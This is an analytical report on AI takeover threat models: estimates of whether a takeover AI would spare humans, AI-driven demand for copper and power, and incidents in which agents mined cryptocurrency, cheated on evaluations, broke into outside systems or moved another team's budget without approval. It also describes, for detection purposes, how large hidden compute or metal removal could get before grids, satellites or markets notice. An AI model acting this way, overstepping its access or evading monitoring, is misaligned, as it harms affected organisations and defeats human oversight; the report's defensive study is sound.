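The companion page says that an AI might boil off the oceans to cool its computers. That would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, which equals more than 600 years of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or about ten seconds of the Sun's total output. Only a system that had brought huge amounts of energy to the Earth from elsewhere could do this, and the heat would kill people long before the water was gone.

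### Would slight concern be enough?

In his reply to Soares, Christiano accepts that sparing people would set an AI back, but he thinks the loss is so small that even a faint preference would determine whether it spared them. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI's expansion by about a month rather than a year. Human societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources, or about $100 a year for all of humanity, on many odd purposes, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. He thinks an AI with similarly messy preferences would probably care at least slightly about the civilisation that built it, although it might also slightly prefer people dead.

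Soares answered that his post was only about an AI completely indifferent to people. He and Christiano largely agree about what such an AI would do, but disagree about how likely complete indifference is. Soares thinks making an AI care even a little, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, gives the fullest version of Christiano's position. He thinks that by sparing people, an AI would delay its expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month, and would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He estimates about an 85% chance that an AI which has taken over would be motivated enough to accept those losses, and about a 20% chance that such slight motivation would fail to save people. Together, these estimates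 give about a 70% chance that the motivation exists and is enough.

Greenblatt suggests that an AI might spare people because of its own preferences or because outsiders might reward it for doing so. It might later meet aliens who care about human survival. It might also bargain with distant civilisations it can never contact, if each side can predict what the other would do. Christiano suggests that an AI might also spare people out of caution, worried that its victory was a simulation run by someone who rewards AI systems for being kind. None of these reasons follows from physics, and those involving aliens and simulations are particularly hard to test.

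Greenblatt also describes cases where slight concern for people would not protect them. An impatient AI might give up far more than a billionth of its resources to avoid a month's delay. Rival AI systems in an industrial race might fall behind if they held back. Or the AI might never get round to such a small priority. After allowing for stronger concern and other factors, he estimates that industrial expansion would kill a large share of people in about 25% of takeovers, and everyone in about 15%. When he includes other causes, such as killing people to take over, he puts the chance of extinction if AI takes over at about 25%, with half of all people dying on average. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

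The 85% is the most doubtful figure. One reader put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%, partly because training good enough to produce such concern would probably have prevented the takeover. A tiny share can also still be a large amount. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes sent from the solar system at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion galaxies, a billionth of which is four galaxies. An AI that sets aside a fixed share of its wealth for minor concerns might give up those four for humanity's sake, but one that compares humanity directly with four galaxies might not.

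John Clark Levin objects that people would fight back. He thinks they are unlikely to die passively as industry expands around them, because that would require the AI to disempower everyone almost instantly. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, whereas Greenblatt expects many outcomes in between. If Levin is right, an AI that cared slightly about people might not spare them once they had become a threat.

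### Survival without the cities

People could survive and still lose everything they have built. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very little concern for people might destroy the biosphere but keep humans alive in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks could use only a trillionth of its resources. He estimates that preserving the Earth would take more, but still less than a billionth.

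*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 forum essay by Vladimir Nesov, argues that humanity will probably live well but never regain control. In Nesov's view, advanced AI systems would have no use for people's labour, and so no reason to mistreat them the way people mistreat farm animals. Keeping people comfortable would take few resources. The argument requires AI systems to care at least slightly about people, which Nesov thinks could come from training on human writing. He compares this to how people would probably not want to let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if they could save it safely and with almost no resources.

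One commenter replied that an AI might care about people but still convert the biosphere before it had found a way to preserve them. Nesov accepted that a stingy enough AI could let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Humanity would then have a future of some kind, but no working city would survive.

How much a system gives up by sparing people also changes over time. The estimates of a billionth or less apply to a system likely to control stars or galaxies. A system still confined to the Earth would give up much more. To keep warming from its waste heat below 1°C, it would have to stop at 30 to 80 times today's energy use, while a rival that ignored the heat could reach 1,000 times and have at least twelve times as much power. A patient system without rivals would lose far less by stopping, because it could still expand in space from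 a small start. Armstrong and Sandberg's project begins with one square kilometre of panels on Mercury.

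## What have AI systems taken from human infrastructure so far?

Nobody has yet documented an AI system dismantling anything for its metal. But companies buy so much electricity, copper and computer memory to run AI that other buyers have begun to notice. AI agents, models that act through software tools instead of only answering questions, have also sometimes taken computing resources or access that nobody had granted them. The companies' purchases are far larger, but people decide to make them, so they are poor evidence of what an AI system would do if it made the choice itself.

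### What companies buy

The most detailed copper forecast, S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (Yergin, Pascual and colleagues), projects that yearly demand will grow from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040.

| Use | 2025 (million tonnes) | 2040 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, machinery, appliances and other traditional uses | 18 | 23 |
| Electric vehicles, renewable power, batteries and grids | 8.5 | 15.6 |
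| Data centres | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Defence | about 0.3 | nearly 1 |

Data centres, not all of which run AI, account for a tenth of the growth, or about a seventh including the extra power supply they need. Air conditioners would use 2.2 million tonnes in 2040, while data centres could use 1.7 to 2.7 million tonnes, depending on how fast AI spreads and how much power is available.

Without new mines, supply could fall 10 million tonnes short of demand in 2040. Even if data centres stopped growing today, a gap of at least 8 million tonnes would remain.

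But if copper does run short, data centres will probably still get it. Yergin and colleagues put a typical new site for one of the largest cloud companies at 2 gigawatts and $10 billion, and most data centres need 30 to 40 tonnes of copper per megawatt. Such a site therefore needs 60,000 to 80,000 tonnes, worth $0.7 to $1.0 billion at the December 2026 price. If copper doubled in price, the site would cost 7 to 10% more, and probably less, since $10 billion seems too low to include the chips. The owner would presumably pay the extra. House builders can switch to plastic pipes, but aluminium cables are thicker than copper ones and would obstruct the cooling air in a dense AI cluster.

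The same site needs as much copper as 3,000 to 4,000 ordinary eight-storey buildings. Even so, the copper that data centres used in 2025 equals about 0.2% of the copper in use worldwide, and less than a sixth of the discarded copper that the industry loses track of every year.

Electricity is a tighter limit. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, but they cluster in a few countries. In the United States they use about 5%, and Yergin and colleagues expect as much as 14% by 2030. In Ireland the share could reach 23%. These forecasts may be too high, because the power may not be available when data centres need it.

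Total American electricity demand could grow by 2.5% a year. If both forecasts hold, data centres will account for about four-fifths of the growth to 2030, and everyone else's use will rise by only 2 to 3% in five years. Households and factories would be competing with data centres for most of the output of new power stations, though nobody's supply would have to shrink.

Some people are already paying more for electricity. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, uses auctions to set what it pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the total cost to data centres, including some not yet built. That is about $140 for each person in the region, part of it charged to businesses rather than directly to households.

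Some buyers of memory chips lost their supplier altogether. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three companies that make most of the world's computer memory, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply larger customers, chiefly data centres. This is displacement on a small scale, since the factories are still running but their output goes to different customers.

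### Reactors and smelters with new customers

Companies have also used existing sites to power AI. In 2019 the owner of the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania closed its last working reactor because it was losing money. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of the reactor's output, and the owner decided to restart it at an expected cost of $1.6 billion. Restarting an idle reactor doesn't take power away from anyone, although other customers might have liked to buy its output.

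Also in 2024, Amazon bought a data-centre campus beside Susquehanna, another nuclear station in Pennsylvania, but one that already supplied the public. Amazon planned to take up to 960 megawatts directly from the station. Two utility companies objected that other customers would have to cover up to $140 million a year in grid costs that Amazon would avoid. The federal regulator rejected the connection agreement. Amazon and the station's owner later agreed to send the power through the grid, so Amazon now has to help pay for the grid.

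Other buyers want a site mainly for its grid connection. In early 2026 the data-centre company TeraWulf bought Century Aluminum's smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, which had a connection of about 480 megawatts. At 15 megawatt-hours per tonne, that is enough power to make 280,000 tonnes of aluminium a year. The smelter had been idle since 2022 because electricity had become too expensive, so the sale did not interrupt production. But it ended the chance of a restart at a time when copper is scarce and aluminium is the obvious substitute.

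These deals are the lawful equivalent of seizing infrastructure in working order. The buyers want the reactor's output or the smelter's power lines, so they need the reactor or the lines to keep working. If old smelting equipment at Hawesville is scrapped, it will be because the new owner wants the space.

### What agents have taken without permission

In the known cases, AI agents have sought computing power, money and access to other people's systems, but not metal, land or any other physical material. This is weak evidence about whether AI systems would dismantle infrastructure, because these agents worked entirely through software and could not take anything apart.

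In the clearest diversion of a resource, a coding model called ROME used GPUs meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that can earn digital coins. Its developers were training it on Alibaba's cloud. *Let It Flow* (2025), their technical report, describes how a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network, but the alerts returned in several training runs, and their timing matched when the model was running code.

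The model had not been prompted to do this. The developers call the mining and other unauthorised actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, which is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The word "instrumental" is doubtful here, because mining coins doesn't help a model fix a bug and the developers themselves say the tasks didn't require it. Their account doesn't show what the coins were for or whether the model earned any.

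More mundane explanations for the mining are possible. Hackers who break into servers often install mining software, and a model trained on many accounts of this might copy the pattern once it had access to a server. Models also try many actions during training, and mining may have been one that nothing discouraged. The account gives no amounts, so we can't tell how much computing the developers lost.

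In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this largely to cheating. The agents were taking a very hard cybersecurity test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. The agents looked elsewhere for answers, and for any credentials or access that might lead to answers.

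METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents over the week of the incident. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on the whole test, and then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. According to OpenAI, much of that effort was pointless. The agents had read a public description of the test and believed the scoring program would check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's version didn't.

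Of these incidents, this one looks most like instrumental convergence. Agents with different tasks pooled their computing power. Some stopped thinking about their own task and gathered credentials, information and access because these might be useful to the group. But OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar tricks, and that agents readily adopted goals from one another's messages. One agent hesitated over an action it thought unauthorised, until another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. The agents could have done all of this without bringing a lasting goal with them.

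The agents also caused a minor case of displacement on 4 July, before the break-in at Hugging Face, when their heavy traffic took down an internal OpenAI software service. They were using the service themselves and had no apparent reason to want it to fail.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of those runs. Anthropic mainly blames a configuration error. The prompts described the models as having no internet access when they did, so the models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

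In one of these runs, a model decided that it needed an email account, a phone number to open the account, and money to get the phone number. It tried several ways to get the money and failed, then found a free email provider and stopped trying. This is a small example of Gallow's point that resources can be useful for a goal without being worth pursuing.

Anthropic saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. It has an interest in reaching that conclusion about its own product, and was arranging for METR to review the incidents. Of the three models involved, the oldest continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped.

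Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches* (2026) reports that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. One agent invented online identities to get into secure systems.

### Hungry agents in simulated worlds

The cause of an incident is hard to determine because there is no planned comparison. Experiments can change one condition at a time, but the most dramatic ones are not the most informative.

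In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a simulated world where agents use up energy at every step and die when it runs out. In one test, two agents started next to each other with little energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent, killing it for its energy, in 83% of trials. Two Gemini models attacked in half of their trials, and the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave some of its energy away in 83% of trials.

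The researchers see this as evidence of a survival instinct. But they told every agent that it could attack and kill others to get their energy, and gave it no other goal. When they added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. They suggest that the instinct must be genuine, since the model fought less when it thought it was only playing. Role-play explains the drop at least as well, because a model that was just continuing a story would also act differently when a sentence changed the story. Judging by the percentages, there were also probably only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time.

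*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a similar simulation that includes a power grid the agents are forbidden to tap. In one example, the shared battery ran out after a single round, and three of the four agents went straight to the grid. In another, an agent with plenty of power headed there on the first turn to get ahead of the others. A model trained on many stories may well infer that a forbidden grid was included because someone is going to use it.

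### Does training make it worse?

If reinforcement learning rewards success by any means, behaviour like ROME's might become more common as training continues. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), using 16 successive versions of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. They gave each version the same 76 written tasks and had another AI model judge whether its answers showed the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts, such as reasoning about evading shutdown or running copies of itself.

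The share of such answers was 25% after the first round of fine-tuning and 38% just before reinforcement learning began. It peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end. The share also ended lower than it started in a larger version of the model. During reinforcement learning, the model earned rewards for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding.

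The result counts against a simple rule that more reinforcement learning means more of this behaviour, but it provides little evidence about resource acquisition, because none of the test's six categories covers it and the model only wrote answers. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of the answers overall and on only 55% near the peak. The test also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. If the later versions reasoned at greater length, some of their answers may have ended before the behaviour appeared.

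### Taking another team's budget

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports the most useful experiment on this question. Ten models were given seven ordinary computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to deal with a budget shortfall and could move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it had to submit a training job before a deadline and could use a GPU account that wasn't its own. A program checked what each agent did, so the result didn't depend on what the agent wrote about its intentions.

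Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The researchers ran every task under eight conditions, with 210 runs in each. The counts for six of the conditions can be calculated from the differences the researchers report.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Rules on the shortcut vague | 14 |
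| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Raising the stakes did not change how often agents took the shortcut, but blocking the official route made them about nine times as likely to take it. They hardly ever took it when it was useless, which is fairly good evidence that they took it because it worked. Role-play is a less likely explanation here than in the survival simulations, because the setting was mundane and the prompt never suggested the shortcut. A search of the transcripts found only 11 runs in which an agent clearly suspected a test, although others may have suspected one without saying so.

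This supports one part of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents sometimes take what isn't theirs when they can't finish a task any other way. It doesn't show that agents with different final goals would all seek the same things, since each agent was only trying to finish its assigned task. In 173 of 210 runs, agents didn't take the shortcut even though the official route was blocked.

Two Gemini models produced two-thirds of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced none. Three tasks, including the budget task, accounted for 73 of the cases. The GPU task was not one of them, so agents borrowed the other account in at most 13 of 240 runs. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 instead reported that it was short of credits and left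 the task unfinished.

In most cases, agents tried the official procedure first and turned to the shortcut when it stalled. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran a small follow-up with the Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common. With the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models of the policy reduced this to 4, as did giving them an approved way to report that the task couldn't be finished. OpenAI also lists the lack of a safe way out of very hard tasks as one cause of the July break-in.

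## What could satellites, power data and metal markets detect?

A program checked everything the agents did, so researchers could count how often the agents took shortcuts. Nobody keeps a comparable record of the world's cables, buildings and power stations, so anyone watching for an AI system that takes physical resources has to rely on data collected for other purposes, such as maps of building materials, electricity meter readings and scrap prices. These sources differ greatly in how much has to go missing before anyone notices.

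### Weighing buildings from orbit

Satellites can measure the size of buildings, which researchers can use to estimate their mass. Haberl and colleagues used a map that divides the world into cells 90 metres wide. Satellite images show the area that buildings cover in each cell, and radar measurements give their height. The researchers multiplied area by height to get volume, then multiplied the volume by a material intensity, which is the typical mass of each material per cubic metre of that kind of building. They drew on 587 material intensity values from 93 earlier studies.

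For example, suppose buildings cover 30% of a cell and are 10 metres high on average. The cell has an area of 8,100 square metres, so it contains 24,300 cubic metres of building. At 350 kilograms per cubic metre, roughly the European average in the study, the buildings weigh 8,500 tonnes, or about 1 million tonnes per square kilometre.

The method estimates that the world's buildings weighed 547 billion tonnes in 2019, with a range from 391 to 672 billion. That range reflects only uncertainty in the material intensities. When Haberl and colleagues compared their map with local studies, the local figures ranged from 53% to 200% of theirs. The lowest was for Gothenburg, where many buildings are made of wood.

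*Mapping and modelling global mobility infrastructure stocks* (Wiedenhofer, Baumgart and colleagues, 2024) estimates the mass of roads and railways by multiplying length by width by tonnes per square metre. A kilometre of motorway 25 metres wide weighs about 43,000 tonnes at the paper's average figure for tonnes per square metre, and between 28,000 and 74,000 tonnes across its range. The lengths come from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers edit, so a road that someone had dug up would stay in the data until a volunteer deleted it. The resulting map has cells about 9 kilometres wide.

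Neither map is much use for detecting dismantling. Metal makes up only 5.4% of the mass of buildings, so even if someone removed all of it from a district, the change would be smaller than the error in the estimate. Ordinary railway track weighs 0.41 tonnes per square metre. About 0.03 tonnes of that is steel, copper or wood in the rails, sleepers and wires, and the rest is gravel and concrete.

The estimate for a stripped building would not change, because its volume would be the same. The maps also lag behind events. The building map describes 2019 and uses source data from as far back as 2012, according to DLR, the German space agency that publishes it. Researchers have mapped several countries, including Germany and the United States, in 10-metre cells, according to CORDIS's *Understanding the Role of Material Stock Patterns*. Smaller cells make it easier to detect a missing house, but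 not missing wires.

### Does demolition show up before construction?

Single images are available much sooner than stock maps. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, with pixels 10 metres wide, and the images are free. If a large building disappears, the next cloudless image will show that it is gone.

Construction takes longer than demolition but gives more warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts a data centre's usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months, and land clearing and foundations are visible long before the building opens. Demolition is quicker to detect once it has started, but a new smelter to process the scrap might be visible before any demolition began.

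Images can also contradict an owner's announcements. In April 2025 the company Khazna reported that the steel structures of its new data centre in the United Arab Emirates were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

Commercial images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less show transformers and cooling equipment, but cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, covering all the world's land once would cost about $2.2 billion, so analysts usually need a reason to look at a particular place.

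Before the newer maps, researchers often estimated the mass of buildings from the brightness of their lights in night-time satellite images. These images have a resolution of only about 0.5 to 1 kilometre, and the sensors can't distinguish bright city centres from very bright ones. The images are better at showing when a district has lost power, because satellites record the lights every night.

### Counting fans

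Large data centres are easier to measure than most buildings because they have to get rid of so much heat. The research group Epoch AI looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it then estimates the power available to the computers:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

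The overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers. At a Google site in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

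Its public database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard data centers are also hard to measure because they have no obvious fans outside. The electricity supplier and local government may still know about a site that is missing from the database.

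Ordinary photographs show whether a data centre exists, but not whether it is running. Thermal images can help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips running day and night keep a building at a fairly steady temperature. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with pixels as small as 3.5 metres. Its operator, SatVu, reports in *First light, real insight* (2026) that the satellite imaged a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. However, SatVu chose this example to advertise its service, and one success doesn't show how often thermal images mislead.

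### How large could a hidden load be?

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates how detection gets harder as data centres get smaller. It measures size by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Each H100 needs about 1 kilowatt, including power for supporting equipment.

| Load | H100 chips | Best chance of detection | What it could pass for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 100,000 | Satellite images, permits, requests for a grid connection | Another company's data centre |
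| 10 megawatts | 10,000 | Cooling towers in satellite images, electricity records | A factory or a cryptocurrency mine |
| 1 megawatt | 1,000 | Electricity records | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 kilowatts | 100 | A thermal camera on a drone, a meter on the local transformer | Any mid-sized business |

Data centres become much easier to recognise in satellite images at about 10 megawatts. One of that size fits into 2,000 square metres, so it gives off about 5 kilowatts of heat per square metre of floor, five times as much as strong sunlight delivers. It usually needs cooling towers, which are rare on such small buildings, whereas a 1-megawatt data centre can use the same chillers as a hotel. In one test, an automatic classifier of satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, though four is a small sample. None of this accounts for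 owners who try to hide their data centres.

A grid company can look for unmetered loads by comparing the electricity it sends out with the electricity it bills for. Suppose a district uses 500 megawatts on average and normally loses 6% in the wires, give or take half a percentage point. An unmetered load of 2.5 megawatts would be within the normal variation. But for a local transformer supplying 200 kilowatts, half a percentage point is 1 kilowatt, so a meter on the transformer could reveal a theft of a few kilowatts.

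Illegal cryptocurrency miners have hidden large amounts of power use by splitting it across many sites. The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025) reports that Malaysia's national electricity company found 13,827 premises stealing power between 2020 and August 2025, at a loss of about $1.1 billion. If a kilowatt-hour is worth 10 cents, the thefts averaged about 220 megawatts. The true average is probably higher, because the company counted only the sites it found. The search relies on drones with thermal cameras, handheld sensors and tip-offs. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) reports that miners played recorded bird noises to cover the sound of their machines, and that some neighbours complained about the noises.

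The hidden load in Iran is about ten times as large. Iran International reports that the state power company estimates illegal miners use nearly 2,000 megawatts, or 5% of the country's electricity. About 700,000 machines share this load, so each uses only about 3 kilowatts. When the internet went down during the 2025 conflict with Israel, consumption fell by 2,400 megawatts, which the company attributed to miners going offline. Some of the fall may have come from offices and shops closing because of the war and the outage. The company also has a motive to blame miners for its power cuts.

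So a single undisguised load of up to about 10 megawatts could go unnoticed, and thousands of small ones could add up to a few gigawatts in a country with poor metering. An AI system could spread its computing across many such sites, but it would need enough chips. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that roughly a million AI chips are unaccounted for worldwide. At 1 kilowatt each, they would use about 1 gigawatt.

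Heavy industry is much harder to split up. A hidden aluminium smelter using 10 megawatts would produce about 5,800 tonnes a year, less than a ten-thousandth of world output. An AI system could hide a workshop this way, but not an industrial economy that doubled every year.

### Requests for power, and power without a grid

Large loads usually appear in records before they use any electricity, because their owners have to request a grid connection. In Texas, requests to the grid operator ERCOT had reached 438 gigawatts by late May 2026, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. That is about five times the grid's record demand.

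Most of this demand does not exist yet, and much of it may never exist. lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, an unofficial compilation of ERCOT's figures, counts only 3.9 gigawatts in operation in March. Companies can join the queue by filling in a form, and ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* quotes an industry representative who says speculators do so without a financed or approved project. The most useful category in ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) is "observed energized", which counts the peak power that projects have used. The process covers only loads above 75 megawatts, so a company could build several smaller sites without appearing in the queue.

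A site that generates its own electricity can avoid the queue. In spring 2025, a flight commissioned to look for gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis photographed 35 of them, although the Federation of American Scientists reports that the company had permission for only 15. Turbines can also be detected through their fuel use, because producing 100 megawatts at 35% efficiency takes about 27,000 cubic metres of gas an hour, which a pipeline company would notice. Solar panels need no fuel, but at 20 watts per square metre, a 10-megawatt load needs half a square kilometre of them.

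Official statistics are only beginning to cover such sites. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency, launched voluntary pilot surveys of 196 companies with data centres (EIA 2026). The pilots cover on-site generation, and the agency plans a compulsory national survey. These surveys should improve estimates of ordinary growth, but an owner who wants to hide a data centre is unlikely to report it.

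### What would a metal shortage look like?

Metal markets provide data much faster than material accounts do. The London Metal Exchange publishes prices and warehouse stocks every working day. But prices move for many reasons. As a rough assumption, suppose an extra 1% of demand raises the copper price by 3% in the short run. A secret buyer taking 280,000 tonnes a year, about 1% of demand, would then raise the price by 3%. By comparison, the price fell by 15% in five weeks in autumn 2026. To move the price that much, the buyer would need 1.4 million tonnes a year, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

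Warehouse stock figures can mislead too, because they leave out copper that factories and traders store privately. In 2025 traders moved large amounts of copper into American warehouses because they expected tariffs. Stocks there rose while copper became harder to get elsewhere.

The scrap discount, the gap between refined and scrap prices, is a more specific indicator. A refinery can pay at most the refined price minus the cost of processing the scrap. If refined copper sells for $12,000 a tonne, processing costs $300, and the refinery keeps a margin of $400, it pays $11,300 for the copper in scrap, a discount of $700. When mines can't supply enough copper, refineries compete for scrap to fill idle furnaces. They might accept a margin of $100, which would narrow the discount to $400.

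Fastmarkets' *Copper recycling must accelerate to meet green energy demand, IEA says* (2024) reports that the discount on clean copper scrap shipped to China in October 2024 was 13 to 22 US cents per pound, or about $290 to $490 a tonne. The discount on lower-quality scrap was 22 to 35 cents. These discounts were roughly 3 to 5% and 5 to 8% of the copper price, respectively. Traders expected tight supply to narrow them in 2025. The gap of about 6% for bright wire in Guangdong in December 2025 doesn't show whether the traders were right, because it comes from a domestic market with different taxes and grades.

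How an AI system affected the discount would depend on what it did with the metal:

| What the system does | Likely effect on the scrap discount |
|---|---|
| Buys large amounts of scrap | Narrower |
| Buys large amounts of refined copper | Wider at first, then narrower as refineries seek more scrap |
| Strips buildings and sells the scrap | Wider |
| Strips buildings and uses the metal itself | Little or none |

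A narrow discount on scrap relative to the exchange price is a sign of scarcity, but a normal discount wouldn't rule out dismantling. The discount could also widen without any new scrap if dealers raise their prices more slowly than the exchange price rises during a sudden rally.

Customs statistics can show where scrap goes, usually a month or two later. Analysts can compare what one country says it exported with what another says it imported. But metal that stays in the country doesn't appear in these figures, and exporters can label scrap as something else. Analysts could also use police reports of metal theft, but they would first have to subtract the increase that a higher copper price normally causes.

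### How much copper could vanish from a city?

A city of 1 million people with the North American average of about 225 kilograms of copper per person would contain about 225,000 tonnes. The table gives rough estimates of how much of it someone would have to remove secretly before different sources revealed the loss.

| Source | Copper missing before it shows | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Power cuts | 17 kilograms | Minutes |
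| Local scrap dealers | About 11 tonnes a week | Days to weeks |
| Satellite images | About 20 tonnes, if a whole building goes | Days to weeks |
| Customs statistics | Perhaps thousands of tonnes a month | One to three months |
| The city's material accounts | About 70,000 tonnes, if ever | Years |

The first figure is the amount of copper in 20 metres of the small cable that connects a Swedish house to the grid. When someone cuts this cable, the house loses power and the residents call the electricity company. Cutting a larger cable can trigger an alarm in the control room even if another route keeps customers supplied. An AI system that had broken into the company's software might suppress the alarm, but it couldn't stop the calls so easily. The repair crew would find the cable missing but might not find out who had taken it.

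If 3% of the city's copper comes out of service each year and people recover 43% of that, as the industry's world figures imply, the city's scrap dealers normally receive about 55 tonnes of copper a week. They might well notice an increase of a fifth, or 11 tonnes, which is about as much as the wiring in 110 houses. They would not notice copper that the taker melted privately or sent to another city. World scrap supply was about 16 million tonnes in 2024, so even all of the city's copper would add only 1.4% to a year's supply and might not noticeably change the scrap discount.

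Satellites would show the loss of an ordinary eight-storey building, which contains about 20 tonnes of copper. If an AI system removed the wiring but left the walls standing, satellites might show only the trucks hauling it away.

The accounts come last because they are uncertain. Even if the city's total were as reliable as a good national one, for which estimates typically differ by 30%, a loss of nearly 70,000 tonnes would fall within that range. Comparing two years with the same method would cancel some errors, but copper that disappeared without entering trade or waste statistics would stay in the accounts until its assumed lifetime ran out. The whole city's copper is only about 0.26% of the combined stock of the United States and Canada.

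An AI system trying to take copper unnoticed would start with cable that nobody was using. If the city has 500,000 electricity customers and as much disused cable per customer as Gothenburg, the system could remove about 3,400 tonnes of copper without causing a power cut. But even if all of it were in large cable with 3.3 kilograms of copper per metre, recovering it would mean digging about 1,000 kilometres of trench. Residents would see the crews, but if the crews had permits and said they were clearing out old cable, few people would have reason to report them.

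## How could hostile acquisition be told from ordinary growth?

An observation helps decide between explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the others. A crew digging up old cable would dig the same trench whether it worked for the grid company, a scrap dealer or an AI system, so the trench alone can't show which of them hired the crew.

An AI system's acquisition counts as hostile here if the people responsible for the system did not agree to it or can no longer undo it. Ordinary growth can also take away people's farmland or cheap electricity, but humans chose it and can still stop it.

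### What each explanation predicts

The table compares ordinary investment with seizure, dismantling and displacement by an AI system. The entries are judgments, since nobody has yet observed an AI system doing any of the three on a large scale.

| What to watch | Ordinary investment | Seizure in working order | Dismantling | Displacement | Does it differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and control | Owners can overrule their AI systems | Owners may stay the same on paper but can't overrule the system | Whoever removes the equipment needs control only briefly | The new users may have bought the land lawfully | Yes, for seizure |
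| Electricity use | Rises | Rises | Rises overall, stops at stripped sites | Rises | Hardly |
| Service to human customers | Continues | Continues while the system gains from it | Stops | Shrinks or costs more | Yes, for dismantling |
| Metal flows | More metal from mines and ordinary scrap | Little change | Metal from equipment still in use | More metal from mines | Yes, for dismantling |
| Robot production | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises | No |
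| Land use | New sites, within planning rules | Little change | Structures disappear and nobody rebuilds them | Farmland and towns give way to power plants and factories | Partly |
| Agent behaviour | Agents keep to their instructions | Agents gather access, money or permissions without instructions | Agents order removals that nobody asked for | Agents may keep to their instructions | Yes, if someone keeps logs |

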